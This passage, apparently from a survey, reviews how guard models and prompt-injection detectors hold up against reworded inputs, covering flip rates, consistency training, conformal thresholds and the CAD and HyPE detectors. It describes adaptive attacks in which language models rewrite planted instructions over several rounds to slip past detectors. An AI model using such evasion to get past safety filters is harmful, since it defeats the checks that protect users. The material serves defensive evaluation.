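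When the general-purpose model gpt-oss-120b was the guard, changing only the spacing altered 12.7% of verdicts, and the rewordings altered 12.4% to 14.9%. Without the spacing control, a tester would have wrongly attributed nearly all of these changes to paraphrase. Averaged over the six rewordings, no general-purpose model changed its verdicts more than 1.4 percentage points more often than it did for spacing. Some guards fine-tuned for this task were more sensitive to rewording. The difference was 3.5 points for ShieldAgent and 1.8 points for AgentDoG.

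ShieldAgent's flip rate also depends on how flips are counted. Each of the six rewordings flipped between 2.4% and 7.1% of the model's verdicts, with an average of 5.1%. The share of actions whose verdict flipped at least once must be between 7.1%, if the flips overlapped as much as possible, and 30.6%, if they never overlapped.

These results may differ from the high flip rates that Pinneri and Louizos found because the two teams reworded different text. Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded the user's request, but an agent guard also receives a record of the agent's actions, which may be enough for a verdict. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate guard they tested, gave identical verdicts when they removed the request. Pinneri and Louizos reworded replies, and a guard that labels a reply has to base its verdict mainly on the reply itself.

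### Training for consistent scores

Pinneri and Louizos next used paraphrase sets to fine-tune the six guard models without any safety labels. For each set, the training program takes the model's current scores p₁ to pₙ and calculates a common target t. It then adjusts a small number of added weights to reduce the average distance between the scores and the target:

loss = (|p₁ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|) / n

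The simplest target is the mean of the scores, but this can teach a model to label harmful text as safe. Suppose five paraphrases of a harmful text score 0.18, 0.27, 0.38, 0.88 and 0.98, where 1 means safe. The model labels three of them unsafe, but training pulls all five toward the mean of 0.54, which counts as safe. The loss measures only how closely the scores agree, so it doesn't correct this mistake. A model that gave every text a score of 1 would have a loss of zero.

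In the experiments, mean targets usually produced the lowest flip rates, but they also pushed scores upwards, and some models no longer gave any reply a confidently unsafe score. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a collection of chatbot replies with human safety labels, fell by about 1% on average. Median targets also reduced accuracy. They are less sensitive to extreme scores, but they still follow the majority of the paraphrases, even when it is wrong.

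Pinneri and Louizos therefore designed a target that depends on how the scores are spread. The program first converts each score to a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). It then finds the quartiles Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃, which divide the ordered logits into four equal parts, and calculates Bowley's skewness:

skewness = (Q₁ + Q₃ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁)

A positive value means that a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, so the program sets a low target, such as the 25th percentile. A negative value means that a few score much less safe, so it sets a high target, such as the 75th percentile. When the scores are roughly symmetric, the target is about the 40th percentile.

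The logits of the five scores above are about −1.5, −1, −0.5, 2 and 4. Their quartiles are −1, −0.5 and 2, so the skewness is (−1 + 2 + 1)/3, or 0.67. The target is the 25th percentile, −1, which corresponds to a score of 0.27. Training now pulls all five paraphrases toward "unsafe".

The same rule can reduce safety. For the logits −4, −2, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the skewness is −0.67 and the target logit is 1, which corresponds to a score of 0.73. Training then raises the two lowest scores to "safe". This is correct if unusual wording caused the low scores, but wrong if those two paraphrases made a hidden insult explicit.

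The next table shows results before and after training with the skew-aware target. The average flip rate gives equal weight to the three bands.

| Guard model | Average flip rate | Flip rate, replies scored 0.5 or higher | BeaverTails accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 0.54% → 1.59% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 1.29% → 2.90% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
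| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 1.48% → 2.33% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 4.28% → 3.63% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 1.09% → 1.78% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 0.84% → 3.56% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

After training, the average flip rate fell by more than half, and accuracy rose for every model except the smaller Granite Guardian. But for five of the six models, flips became more common among replies that scored as safe, a group with far more replies than those that scored as unsafe. Llama Guard 3 8B's flip rate over all replies was at least 1.59% after training. Its rate before training was lower than that unless more than 1.8% of replies had scored below 0.5. If only 22 of more than 1,500 replies (under 1.5%) had scored that low, training increased the model's flip rate over all replies. Some of the new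 flips may be improvements, because a stricter model can flag harmful paraphrases that it previously allowed.

A guard model can become more consistent across paraphrases without becoming more accurate. ShieldGemma 2B's average flip rate fell by 81%, the largest reduction, but its accuracy on BeaverTails remained about 49%.

Pinneri and Louizos also tested the models on styles absent from the training data: Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk. Before training, these styles flipped 6% to 49% of confidently safe replies, compared with less than 1% for ordinary paraphrases. Training reduced flips of confidently unsafe replies in all six models but increased flips of confidently safe replies in three, including the larger Granite Guardian, where they rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. Training therefore made the models only partly resistant to new styles.

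Flip rates within a band can also fall without any of the model's labels changing. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T to make a model's confidence match its accuracy. This moves no score across 0.5, so every label stays the same. With T = 5, for example, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.69, which is still labeled safe but is now in the ambiguous band. ShieldGemma 2B's flip rate in that band fell from 51% to 3% after scaling because many stable replies had moved into it. Pinneri and Louizos explain this effect and report that flip rates on either side of 0.5 stay the same.

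### Setting a threshold from harmless paraphrases

In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi (2026) tested five classifiers (Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4) on paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts. At their default thresholds, which an operator can change without retraining the model, the classifiers flagged between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases. The original prompts came from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two collections of harmless requests that can sound dangerous, so ordinary prompts should cause fewer false alarms.

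Punjabi treats each verdict as a statistical test of the assumption that a prompt is harmless. The test relies on exchangeability, which means that the scores of a harmless prompt and its paraphrases are equally likely to occur in any order. If a harmless prompt has nine paraphrases and no scores are tied, the prompt therefore has a one in ten chance of scoring highest.

This makes it possible to calculate a p-value from ranks alone. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, give the standard formula for a new text with harm score s and n harmless comparison texts:

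p = (1 + number of comparison texts that score s or higher) / (n + 1)

Suppose nine harmless paraphrases have harm scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.22, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.55. A prompt with a score of 0.45 has one paraphrase above it, so p = 2/10, or 0.2. A prompt with a score of 0.60 has none above it, so p = 1/10, or 0.1. If the detector flags prompts with a p of 0.1 or less, it flags at most one in ten harmless prompts on average, however poor its scores are. Nine paraphrases cannot give a p below 0.1, and a false-alarm limit of 1% would need at least 99 paraphrases.

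Punjabi's method applies this principle by setting a separate threshold for each prompt. It reduced false alarms on harmless prompts to between 11% and 23%, a reduction by a factor of up to 7.7. The method would have increased false alarms for a classifier that flagged only 5% of harmless prompts at its default threshold, because no calibrated rate was below 11%.

The guarantee holds only if the versions are exchangeable. A language model's paraphrases may be longer or more polite than the user's own wording, which may affect a classifier's scores. Punjabi found that the p-values were far from evenly distributed, with a largest gap of 0.13 to 0.28 between the observed and expected cumulative shares. Under exact exchangeability, they would be evenly distributed for any classifier, unless scores were tied. Either the prompts and their paraphrases differed in ways that affected the scores, or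 many scores were tied. Bista and colleagues note that if the harmless texts seen in use differ from the comparison texts, the limit on false alarms rises from the intended rate α to α + ε, where ε is the largest possible difference between the two in the probability of any outcome.

The per-prompt thresholds also made the classifiers much worse at detecting attacks. On JailbreakBench, the share of harmful prompts they detected fell from 36–100% to 10–42%. Four of the five classifiers detected only 10–14%, roughly the rate at which the method flags harmless prompts.

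A likely reason is that rewording a harmful prompt produces more harmful prompts. Suppose a harmful prompt scores 0.90 and its nine paraphrases score between 0.80 and 0.95. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would flag all ten. But to get a p of 0.1, the prompt would have to score above all nine paraphrases, and it doesn't. The test checks only whether the prompt scores unusually high among its own rewordings, so it ignores how high the whole group scores. If the prompt and its paraphrases are exchangeable, the detector flags about one in ten harmful prompts, the same rate as for harmless ones.

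Llama Guard 4 still caught 42%, and Punjabi interprets this as a sign that it has learned to ignore paraphrase. But if the method compares each harmful prompt with its own paraphrases, a high detection rate could instead mean that rewording lowered Llama Guard 4's scores, so the original prompts scored highest. A detector that ignored paraphrase completely would give all ten versions the same score, so p would be 1 and it would flag none of them.

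Comparing every prompt with one shared collection of harmless texts avoids this problem, because a harmful prompt no longer raises its own threshold. Punjabi also proposes a version that is easier to deploy and uses split-conformal calibration, which typically works this way. Bista and colleagues tested the approach on phishing emails, with 2,000 legitimate emails as the shared collection and a false-alarm limit of 1%. For Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, false alarms fell from 4.0% to 0.8% and detection from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, false alarms fell from 1.5% to 0.1%, but detection fell from 88.7% to 56.4%.

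GPT-4o lost so much detection because it used only ten different scores. When many emails share a score, a threshold must flag all of them or none, so the strictest permitted threshold can be much stricter than necessary. A fine-tuned BERT classifier with 1,176 different scores lost only 0.1 percentage points of detection. Bista and colleagues then had GPT-4o score each email with some randomness. A single run detected 28.5% of the phishing emails, and the average of three runs detected 73.2%, both with false alarms at about 0.5%. The improvement came from better scores, since calibration only chooses a threshold and cannot change how a detector ranks texts.

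## Training detectors to withstand rewording

Besides training for consistent scores or storing paraphrases, developers can train a detector on malicious examples altered to be harder to catch. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) did this with an embedding-based detector and tested it against attacks that adapt to it.

### A sentence in its context

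The detector CAD (context-aware detection) protects AI agents from malicious instructions planted in the emails, web pages and other outside text they read while carrying out a user's request. CAD checks this text sentence by sentence, deletes every sentence it classifies as malicious and passes the rest to the agent. A false alarm may therefore remove information the agent needs.

Whether a sentence is suspicious depends on its surroundings. "Send the invoice to Anna" is normal in an office email but odd in a restaurant review. CAD uses a frozen encoder, jina-embeddings-v3, to compute two vectors for each sentence. The first is the embedding of the sentence alone. For the second, CAD joins the user's request and the whole document, embeds this text with and without the sentence, and subtracts the second embedding from the first. The difference represents what the sentence adds to the rest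 of the text. A small neural network then turns the 2,048 numbers in the two vectors into a probability that the sentence is malicious.

On AgentDyn, a set of complex agent tasks, an agent with CAD completed 36.7% of users' tasks when there was no attack. It completed 28.3% when CAD ignored the user's request and 16.7% when CAD ignored the surrounding text. The drop to 28.3% may be noise. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 should make CAD delete fewer sentences, but it lowered task completion from 36.7% to 23.3%. On AgentDojo, an older and simpler set of tasks, the three versions of CAD performed about equally well.

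### Two ways to make training examples harder

Liu and colleagues first trained the network on ordinary examples. A language model wrote the documents, user requests and malicious instructions in these examples, guided by a few samples from AgentDojo's Banking, Slack and Travel tasks. The team then continued training on a mixture of these examples and evasion examples, which are versions of the malicious sentences meant to look harmless. The evasion examples' share of the total weight is α, so α = 0.01 gives them 1%.

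The first method creates evasion examples by changing the vectors directly, without writing any text. In simplified form, the training solves a min–max problem:

min over θ of [ α × Σ max L(g(x + δ), 1) + (1 − α) × Σ L(g(x), y) ], with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here x is a sentence's vector, y is its label (1 for malicious), g is the network and θ is the network's adjustable numbers. The loss L grows as the network's probability moves away from the correct label. The inner maximum finds the shift δ that makes a malicious sentence look most harmless without changing any number in the vector by more than ε. The outer minimum adjusts θ so that the network still flags the sentence.

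For a linear head, the worst shift lowers every number with a positive weight by ε and raises every number with a negative weight by ε. If the weights are 2, −1 and 0.5 and ε is 0.1, the worst shift is (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1), which lowers the raw score by 0.35. CAD's network is not linear, so Liu and colleagues approximate the worst shift with one step of this kind from a random starting point. They set ε for each of the two vectors to 25% of the average absolute value of its numbers. They keep this radius fixed in all their experiments and vary only α.

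Researchers call the set of permitted shifts a ball, although with this limit it is shaped like a box. Real paraphrases can fall outside it. If a sentence's embedding has length 1, moving each of its numbers by a quarter of their average absolute value moves the vector by at most 0.25, so every permitted vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 with the original. A free paraphrase with a similarity of 0.85 is 0.55 away, more than twice as far.

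Most points in the ball probably correspond to no text, and the ball may also contain the embedding of a near-copy with the opposite meaning. A larger ball would include more real paraphrases but also more of these reversals, which Li and colleagues often found to be as close to the original as real paraphrases are. Training on a ball that contained reversals would teach the network to flag harmless text.

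Training on the ball can still help a detector catch paraphrases outside it, because the training moves the decision boundary away from the malicious examples. In a linear head, the worst shift within the ball lowers the raw score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The head still flags the shifted example only if the original score exceeded the threshold by more than that amount, and a margin this large can also be enough to catch a paraphrase far outside the ball.

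The second method creates evasion examples from real text. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash rewrote each malicious instruction three times in each of seven styles, such as polite prose or a numbered list, and was told to preserve the instruction's goal. The team inserted each rewrite into the original document and recomputed the vectors, but did not select the rewrites for their effect on the detector. Some styles go beyond paraphrase by adding content, such as an appeal to a company rule.

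### Gains and costs for the agent

Liu and colleagues measured the effect on the agent, not the detector's error rates. An attack succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wants. In the static test, every attack used the same template. In the adaptive test, Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each planted instruction over six rounds, using the outcome of each attempt against the protected agent. The table gives results on AgentDojo with the older GPT-4o-mini as the agent, and includes two other filters, DataFilter and PIGuard.

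| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks, static | Successful attacks, adaptive | Tasks completed, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 59.6% | 52.5% | 42.1% |
| DataFilter | 64.2% | 12.8% | 33.8% | 46.5% |
| PIGuard | 44.5% | 0.0% | 26.7% | 35.6% |
| CAD | 57.6% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 49.1% |
| CAD, shifted vectors, α = 0.01 | 49.4% | 0.0% | 4.2% | 40.3% |
| CAD, paraphrases, α = 0.01 | 50.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 42.4% |
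| CAD, shifted vectors, α = 0.05 | 44.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 35.4% |
| CAD, paraphrases, α = 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 32.8% |

PIGuard and CAD both stopped every attack in the static test. In the adaptive test, more than a quarter of the attacks got past PIGuard and succeeded, compared with 8% for CAD. CAD therefore had most of its advantage before any training on evasion examples. At α = 0.01, that training halved the number of attacks that still succeeded, but the agent's task completion rate in the absence of attacks fell by about eight percentage points.

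Such a small α probably has a large effect because the network already classifies ordinary examples almost perfectly. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label, so a probability of 0.999 gives a loss of 0.001 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. At α = 0.01, an evasion example with a probability of 0.1 adds 0.023 to the weighted loss, over 20 times as much as an ordinary example with a probability of 0.999.

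Training on shifted vectors and training on paraphrases gave nearly the same tradeoff between safety and completed tasks, although paraphrases tended to preserve slightly more tasks at a given level of safety. This is good evidence that shifted vectors can prepare a detector for real rewording, even if no sentence has those vectors. It also shows that paraphrases written without consulting the detector can prepare it for attacks that adapt to it. However, the adaptive attacker had only six rounds to search. It could add persuasion or disguise as well as change the wording, so the test measures resistance to several kinds of change at once.

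Averages over the three groups of tasks hide large differences. The next table gives adaptive results for training on shifted vectors, with the larger model, Qwen3-235B, as the agent.

| α | Slack: attacks | Slack: tasks | Travel: attacks | Travel: tasks | Banking: attacks | Banking: tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.3% | 52.4% | 7.1% | 57.9% | 6.9% | 50.7% |
| 0.0025 | 36.2% | 56.2% | 7.1% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 61.1% |
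| 0.01 | 22.9% | 57.1% | 6.4% | 29.3% | 1.4% | 62.5% |
| 0.05 | 6.7% | 39.0% | 0.0% | 9.3% | 0.0% | 59.7% |

On Slack tasks, attack success fell from about 36% at the smallest nonzero α in the table to about 7% at the largest, and the agent completed fewer tasks only at the largest α. On Banking tasks, attacks disappeared with no visible drop in task completion. On Travel tasks, where few attacks had succeeded to begin with, the agent's completion rate under attack fell from 57.9% to 9.3%. Its completion rate without an attack also fell, from 55% to 10%, so the detector must have been deleting harmless sentences that the agent needed. An agent that receives little of its source text will rarely follow a planted instruction, so low attack success in that case doesn't show whether the detector recognises paraphrases.

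The Slack result is harder to explain by extra false alarms alone. Without the additional training, lowering CAD's threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 left attack success on Slack at 34.3%. This is only a partial check, because a network that assigns most sentences a probability near 0 or 1 would flag few extra sentences at 0.25. A comparison at equal false-alarm rates, like the one Mishra and colleagues made for prompts, would show how much of the gain comes from better ranking.

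Training on shifted vectors also sharply reduced task completion on AgentDyn, whose tools and tasks did not appear in the training data. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent and α at 0.05, it cut successful adaptive attacks from 8.6% to 2.9%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 36.7% to 7.0%. Liu and colleagues recommend choosing α separately for each application. To do so, an operator would need realistic harmless text from that application, because a larger α would always look better in a test that contained only attacks.

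### Learning only what harmless prompts look like

A detector that learns the range of harmless prompts does not need examples of every attack wording. HyPE, the detector in *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, takes this approach to prompts for image generators and image search. Its encoder places texts in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. This suits hierarchies, which branch into more and more items. HyPE itself learns a single number, a radius R around the centre, and flags every prompt that lies farther out. Training chooses R to minimise

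½R² + (1 / (nν)) × Σ max(0, dᵢ − R)

where dᵢ is the distance of harmless training prompt i from the centre, n is the number of such prompts and ν is a setting. The first term favours a small radius, and the second adds a cost for each harmless prompt outside it. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the two balance when a share νR of the training prompts lies outside. HyPE uses ν = 0.0325, so a radius of 2, for example, would exclude 6.5% of them.

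The radius is the only part of HyPE fitted solely to harmless prompts. The encoder had already been trained on pairs of safe and unsafe images and texts, so harmful examples helped shape the space in which HyPE measures distance. On new prompts from ViSU, the collection that supplied the harmless training prompts, HyPE caught 98% of the harmful ones, and 98% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. It also correctly left 99% of ordinary image captions from a second collection unflagged, but caught only 66% of the harmful prompts in a third collection.

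HyPE withstood style-changing paraphrases better than the detectors it was compared with on two of three datasets, but it missed most prompts from a stronger attack when that attack put enough weight on evading it. The attack used a search program with full access to HyPE's encoder and to the radius within which HyPE treats prompts as harmless. The program searched for prompts similar to a harmful target, with a weight λ on staying inside the radius. HyPE caught 99% of the resulting prompts at λ = 0, 80% at λ = 0.3, 35% at λ = 0.5 and 12% at λ = 1.

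The paper argues that the prompts lost most of their harmful meaning as λ rose, and supports this with example prompts and the images they produced. Letting a harmless prompt through is correct, but the detection rates count every altered prompt as harmful, so they do not show how many of the missed prompts were still harmful. The program also measured similarity with the encoder's own vectors, which do not reliably indicate whether two texts mean the same thing.

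### Removing the link between style and label

A classifier learns to use style only if style helps predict the label. Suppose 80% of harmful training prompts are commands and 80% of harmless ones are questions. A classifier that treats each cue as independent evidence adds ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, to the raw score of a command and subtracts 1.39 from that of a question. Rephrasing a command as a question then lowers its score by 2.77, which reduces a harm probability of 0.90 to 0.36. If half of each group were commands, both adjustments would be ln(0.5/0.5), or zero, so this cue would not affect the score.

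*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies this idea to the training data of two small guard models. Its developers organised about 1.26 million prompts by a written safety policy with 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, they generated harmless counterparts that keep the topic and the alarming vocabulary but change the purpose. For example, the counterpart of "How do I get into my neighbour's email account?" could be "How do I stop someone getting into my email account?" They also used 46 languages across both harmful and harmless prompts. If they had translated only the attacks, the models could have learned to treat an unusual language as a sign of harm.

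Balancing removes only the cues that developers think to balance. HaloGuard's harmless counterparts often have an educational, journalistic, defensive or clinical setting. If harmful prompts rarely have such settings, a model can learn to treat the setting as a sign of harmlessness, which would make it more likely to miss a harmful request with a professional excuse. The training data also include harmful prompts with adversarial disguises, which may offset this effect.

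Across seven public tests, the smaller HaloGuard model flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones on average. It had the best average score of the open guard models in the comparison, some of which are over 30 times larger. These results show that the whole recipe works well, but they do not isolate the effect of the matched prompts, because the models also differ in their underlying networks and other training data. The tests contain no sets of paraphrases, so they do not measure how often rewording a prompt changes HaloGuard's classification.

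### Guarantees for a region of vectors

A mathematical proof can cover every vector in a region, including any produced by rewordings that nobody has tested. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) sought such proofs for three classifiers that they built from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They analysed only the linear head that turns each network's final vector into a harm score, because existing methods give bounds too loose to be useful for a whole network of this kind. They built regions around the vectors of 10,000 harmful exchanges from ToxiGen rather than using balls of fixed radius, which have no clear meaning for text.

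The simplest region is a box, which sets a lowest value lᵢ and a highest value uᵢ for each number in the vector. A linear head adds one term per number, so its lowest score in the box is at a single corner:

lowest z = b + Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ)

If the lowest score in the box is above the threshold, the head flags every vector in it. Suppose two harmful texts have the vectors (1, −1) and (3, 2), the weights are 2 and −1, and b is 0. The raw scores are 3 and 4, which correspond to probabilities of 0.95 and 0.98. The smallest box around both texts also contains (1, 2), where the raw score is 0 and the probability is 0.5. With a probability threshold of 0.6, the head would flag both texts, but the box would fail because it contains (1, 2), even if no text has that vector.

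Every box in the study failed for all three classifiers. Kezins and colleagues take this as proof of safety holes, but for the single boxes around all 10,000 exchanges, the proof adds little to an ordinary test, because any box that contains a harmful text the classifier misses must fail. Some of those exchanges scored only 0.002 to 0.07, far below the thresholds, so running the classifier on them would have revealed the same misses. The smaller boxes the team drew around clusters of similar exchanges also failed.

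The team's second method fits bell-shaped distributions to the harmful vectors and calculates what share of their probability lies above the threshold. That share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT, but it describes the fitted distributions, not real texts. At the same thresholds, GPT-2 caught 85 of 100 harmful test exchanges, Llama caught all 100 and BERT caught 86, so the calculated share is a poor guide to which classifier misses the fewest. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its calculated share to 100%, but BERT then flagged 59 of 100 harmless exchanges, up from 6.

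If the proof had succeeded for a box, the guarantee would have covered every sentence whose vector lies inside, including sentences not yet written. But checking whether a given paraphrase lies inside requires running the encoder on it, and the head can then classify it directly. A guarantee for all paraphrases of a prompt would also need a proven limit on how far rewording can move the vector, which analyzing the head alone cannot provide. For Llama-3.1-8B, the single box contained only 23% of new harmful exchanges, so even a successful proof would not have covered most of them.

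A failed box has a similar limitation. It means the head would pass some vector in the region, but nobody can convert that vector back into text, and there may be no sentence that produces it.

Liu and colleagues suggest that methods with certified robustness could apply to prompt injection, since training on shifted vectors also helped against real rewording. They found that benefit experimentally, but a certificate for the small ball of vector shifts used in training would not guarantee it for free paraphrases outside that ball.

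## What the robustness tests measure and what they miss

A detector can pass one robustness test and fail another, because the tests change different texts, check meaning in different ways and count different errors. The table compares five tests, one each of embeddings, classifiers on frozen embeddings, stored examples, guard models and robust training.

| Test | What changed | Control of word overlap | Check on meaning | Harmless texts changed too | Adaptive | Measure |
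|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Wording, and word swaps | Yes, 95% and 60% | Correction by hand | Only ordinary sentences | No | How often the true paraphrase ranks first |
| Mishra and colleagues | Style, added arguments, disguises, alarming words | No | Labels carried over; a model checked the alarming prompts | Yes | No | AUROC, and harm caught at a matched false-alarm rate |
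| Chang and colleagues | Wording, for up to 20 rounds | No | None beyond the use of synonyms | No | Yes | Share of prompts that pass each stage |
| Pinneri and Louizos | Wording of chatbot replies | No | By the model that wrote them | Yes | No | Label flips per set |
| Liu and colleagues | Instructions planted in documents | No | An attack counts only if the agent carries it out | No | Yes | Successful attacks and completed tasks |

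In both adaptive tests, the teams measured the effect on ordinary users only with harmless text in its original wording, so a detector that flags any unusual phrasing could do well in both.

*Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) tested the geometric detector CurvaLID on harmful prompts in nine languages, including Chinese, Arabic and Swahili, and 400 harmless prompts from English-language collections. Average accuracy was 99.4%, but a program that only checked whether a prompt was in English could have scored about as high.

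Reordering could mislead a tester in the same way. CurvaLID measures curvature, which is how sharply the vectors turn from one word to the next. It is at least 30% higher on average for attacks than for harmless prompts, and an unusual word order may well raise it further. Reordering only the attacks could therefore make them easier to catch. The tester would also have to reorder harmless prompts to see how many the detector then flags by mistake.

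### Crossing meaning with word overlap

A fuller test would vary meaning and word overlap separately. The next table does this for the harmless question "When a scammer calls, how can I protect my neighbour?" It gives one version for each combination of same or changed meaning and high or low word overlap, and each version's Jaccard overlap with the original.

| | High overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|
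| Meaning kept | "How can I protect my neighbour when a scammer calls?" (1.0) | "What keeps the person next door safe from phone fraud?" (0) |
| Meaning changed | "How can I protect a scammer when my neighbour calls?" (1.0) | "What helps a fraudster avoid being caught?" (0.06) |

A good detector would classify the two versions in the top row the same way as the original and rate the two in the bottom row as more likely to be harmful. A classifier that uses only individual words passes on the reordering that keeps the meaning and fails on the one that changes it, while a detector that reacts to every change of order does the opposite. Testing both reorderings of the same prompt distinguishes a detector that follows meaning from one with either fault.

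Most tests of actual detectors compare prompts that have the same meaning but share few words. These include Alanova and colleagues' translations, Liao and colleagues' reworded questions and most of Mishra and colleagues' surface rewordings. Ordinary test sets mostly compare prompts that differ in both meaning and wording, since a random harmful prompt usually shares few words with a random harmless one.

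Most of the embedding tests, such as PAWS and VISLA, fall in the cell with changed meaning and high overlap, but their sentences have no harm labels. Kim and colleagues used 250 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts, which are closer to the inputs a detector receives, but they only compared the embeddings and did not train a detector.

The tests that preserve meaning and keep word overlap high include tests with typing errors and Mishra and colleagues' 236 alarming but harmless prompts, which change only one or two words or phrases. Almost none of these tests reorder words. No test in the first table reorders both harmful and harmless prompts while keeping word overlap above a measured minimum and checking the meaning independently of the rewriting model. Such a test would take little work, because a reader can quickly compare two texts with the same words. It would also show directly whether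 word order affects a harm detector's classification when the request stays the same.

### Checking that the meaning survived

Older work on language classifiers shows that a loose check on rewordings can make a classifier look much weaker than it is. TextFooler, introduced by Jin, Jin and colleagues in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2020), searches for synonym substitutions that change a classifier's label and accepts one only if word vectors and sentence embeddings stay similar enough. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues had people examine the output of TextFooler and a similar program. Many of the rewordings had changed the meaning, and 38% introduced grammatical errors. When the team tightened the similarity limits to match human judgement and added a grammar check, the success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points, which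 means that most of the apparent weakness had come from invalid rewordings.

Embedding similarity is still a common check on paraphrases. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.93 between differently worded versions of an instruction, above a commonly used threshold of 0.80. This alone would be weak evidence, because near-copies with the opposite meaning often score as high as true paraphrases. The researchers therefore also asked three people whether each pair of instructions required the same task, which is a better test for prompts than text similarity.

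Filtering rewordings by their similarity to the original attack is circular when the filter uses the same encoder as the detector. Suppose a detector flags every prompt with a similarity of at least 0.80 to a stored attack, and the tester discards rewordings whose similarity to the original is below 0.80. If the original is in the store, the detector will flag every remaining rewording, even if the encoder is poor.

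With a linear head, the similarity filter limits the result less, because it only caps how far a rewording can move the raw score. If the weight vector has length 10 and the tester keeps only rewordings with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, the score can change by at most 1.41 logits. Any prompt that starts more than 1.41 logits above the threshold is certain to keep its verdict, so the test provides no information about it.

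A robustness test can also be circular when the detector and the filter that selects the paraphrases use the same network. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) describes keeping only paraphrases with a BERTScore of at least 0.9. BERTScore compares two texts by matching their token vectors, which RoBERTa computes in this case. This causes no circularity in the paper, which tests chatbots. But CurvaLID can also use RoBERTa's word vectors, so applying the same filter when testing it would remove the rewordings that change those vectors most. Filtering with an unrelated encoder reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, because different encoders tend to rate free paraphrases too low and near-copies too high. The filtered test set would still have too few new words and too many changed meanings.

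Two-way entailment is a stricter check. A model predicts whether each text implies the other, and the tester keeps the pair only if both implications hold. "The nurse left" implies "A member of staff left", but not the reverse, so the check rejects a paraphrase that loses this detail. It suits statements better than prompts, since a question or command does not imply anything in the ordinary sense until someone rewrites it as a statement such as "The user wants to know how to sharpen a knife". Entailment models can also be insensitive to word order, as Sinha and colleagues found with shuffled sentences. The check may therefore accept a version that swaps the nurse and the patient, which is the kind of error a reordering test most needs to exclude.

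Researchers now often use a large language model to judge whether text is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four such judges, including Llama Guard 3, on chatbot replies that people had labelled as harmful or harmless. On a set with equal numbers of each, the judges' average accuracy was below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Changing the threshold helped little. For one judge and one chatbot, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on which attack produced the replies.

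The near-chance result partly reflects how the researchers chose the replies. People labelled 6,642 replies that another automated judge had classed as harmful, and found that about 78% were harmless. These cases mislead automated judges, so the four judges would probably do better on a random sample. The judges also rated the harm in replies, which is a different task from deciding whether two prompts make the same request. The audit is still a reason not to treat agreement between models as proof, because on some kinds of request the judges were almost unanimous and wrong. When all the other judges were wrong about a reply, the remaining judge's accuracy could be as low as 17%.

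A judge's mistakes matter more in an adaptive test because the judge has many chances to make one. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of the rewordings that have lost the original request, and a search produces 20 such rewordings independently, the probability that the judge accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The search also tends to select these rewordings, because a good detector is more likely to let a harmless one through. In the audit, the attack with the highest reported success rate on one chatbot relied on repeated sampling, and it had the lowest rate after the researchers corrected for the judge's false positives.

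People are slower but can answer a simple question consistently. For *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, Shire and Kim (2026) had two people separately label 200 prompts intended to be harmless. The two agreed on whether a prompt was harmless in 199 cases, but on whether it was related to security in only about 75% of cases. Demirkiran and Ernstberger combined several checks. A program rejected versions that changed names, dates or amounts, or that added urgency or permission. Two language models judged whether the task was the same, and a person then read the results. Of 580 versions in the main set, which included translations and spacing changes, the reader rejected none and repaired one. The strict rules probably removed most errors before that stage, but they also exclude the freer rewordings that ordinary users might write.

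### Rewordings that no longer make the request

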